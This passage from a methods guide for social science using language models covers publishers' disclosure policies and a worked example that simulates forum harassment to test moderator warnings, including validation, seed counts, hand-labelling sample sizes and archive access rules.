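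Publishers' policies focus on disclosure. The ACM's 2026 authorship policy requires authors to describe in the methods section any AI they used in the research, but not AI they used only for writing. It does not require them to explain why they chose a closed model.

ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for major conferences on language technology, tells reviewers not to demand comparisons with closed models. The computational linguist Anna Rogers had proposed a similar rule in 2023, under which a model that is not open and reasonably reproducible can't be a required baseline (quoted in Willison 2023). Such a rule protects authors who use open models but doesn't restrict the use of closed ones. Michaelov and colleagues (2026) knew of no other conference or journal with a policy on the matter.

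### A worked example: harassment in a simulated forum

Suppose a team wants to know whether a moderator's public warning reduces harassment in the rest of a discussion. In an archive of real forum threads, human coders find 100 in which one user has just harassed another. A language model writes the next 20 replies in each thread, sometimes after a warning and sometimes without one. The team compares the share of replies that contain harassment with and without the warning. To guard against LLM hacking, it registers this comparison, its definition of harassment and its choice of models before the main run.

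The team chooses a local open-weight base model as the writing model and puts real replies from the forum in the prompt. The study is about forum users, so it doesn't need a commercial chatbot. A chatbot could also exaggerate the effect of the warning, because a model trained to be polite and follow instructions may obey the moderator more readily than people do.

The team tries several base models on other threads from the archive and keeps the smallest one that passes two tests. The share of harassing replies must be within 3 percentage points of the real forum's, and it must change after a warning by about as much as it does on the real forum. The second test matters more, since a model could write a realistic amount of abuse but respond to warnings differently from people. Moderators tend to step in when a thread is going badly, so the team compares real threads with and without warnings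 that were equally hostile beforehand. If the archive contains too few warnings for this test, the team can report what happens in the simulation but not what would happen on a forum.

The scoring classifier is an open-weight safety model that scores the replies using the team's written definition of harassment. It comes from a different developer because a model that scored its own writing might miss the kinds of abuse it doesn't recognise. The classifier receives the two previous replies for context. Neither it nor the human coders are shown the moderator's warning, because knowing about it could affect their judgement.

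**The number of seeds.** Let $n$ be the number of threads and $k$ the number of seeds per thread in each condition. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the warning's true effect between threads, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation, from seed to seed, of the measured effect in one thread. The standard error of the average effect is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2}{nk}}$$

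A pilot suggests that $\tau$ is about 5 percentage points and $\sigma$ about 15.

| Seeds per thread and condition | Simulated discussions | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 1.58 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 4,000 | 0.60 |

The team chooses ten seeds per thread because doubling the computing time again would gain little. If it could find 200 suitable threads, five seeds for each would give a standard error of 0.59 with the same 2,000 discussions. Every discussion gets its own seed, and the team runs the model in batch-invariant mode so that it can regenerate any discussion.

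**The hand-labelled sample.** The simulation produces 40,000 replies, half in each condition. The team labels a random sample from each half to correct for the classifier's errors. Suppose 10% of replies are harassing, and the classifier has 0.85 sensitivity and 0.95 specificity. With 500 labels per condition, the corrected effect has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, so the team could easily miss a real drop of 3 points. Using 20 seeds instead of 10 would only lower the standard error to 1.6, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of labels. With 2,000 labels per condition, the standard error falls to 1.0.

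The team therefore labels 4,000 replies, which takes about 67 hours at a minute each. A second person labels 400 of them independently. If Krippendorff's alpha is below 0.8, the coders discuss their disagreements, clarify the definition and start again with new replies.

The team repeats the simulation with a base model from another developer, using five seeds per thread, to see whether the result depends on the writing model. It hand-labels 500 replies per condition from this run too, because the classifier may make different errors on another model's writing. The standard error is about 1.7 points, which is small enough to detect a reversed effect but not a slightly smaller one. If the warning works with one model and backfires with the other, the team knows that the result depends on the model but can't tell what people would do.

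A closed model can help check the scoring. GPT-5.5 could label the 4,000 hand-labelled replies for about $17 at the rate in Hilbig's benchmark. The team can compare every answer with a human label and count the refusals, and the main result won't depend on the model staying available.

**The archive.** Some of the files contain abuse or the words of real people, so the team can't publish everything.

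| Files | Reason to keep them | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Registered plan, prompt templates and rejected drafts | Readers can see what the team planned and what else it tried | Public |
| Model files or their hashes, software, settings and seeds | Others can regenerate a single discussion | Public where the licences allow it |
| The 100 real threads and the example replies | A rerun needs them | Researchers who agree to conditions |
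| All generated replies, including failed ones, and their scores | Others can apply a new classifier, even if the model no longer runs | Researchers who agree to conditions |
| Each coder's labels, with numbers in place of the text | Others can check the agreement and the correction | Public |
| Analysis code | Others can recompute the result | Public |

Fang and colleagues advise against releasing data and labels before the experiment is over, because they could end up in a model's training data. When the team submits its paper, it fills in GUIDE-LLM separately for the writing models, the classifier and GPT-5.5. It also names the size of the warning's effect as the finding that most needs a test on other models.
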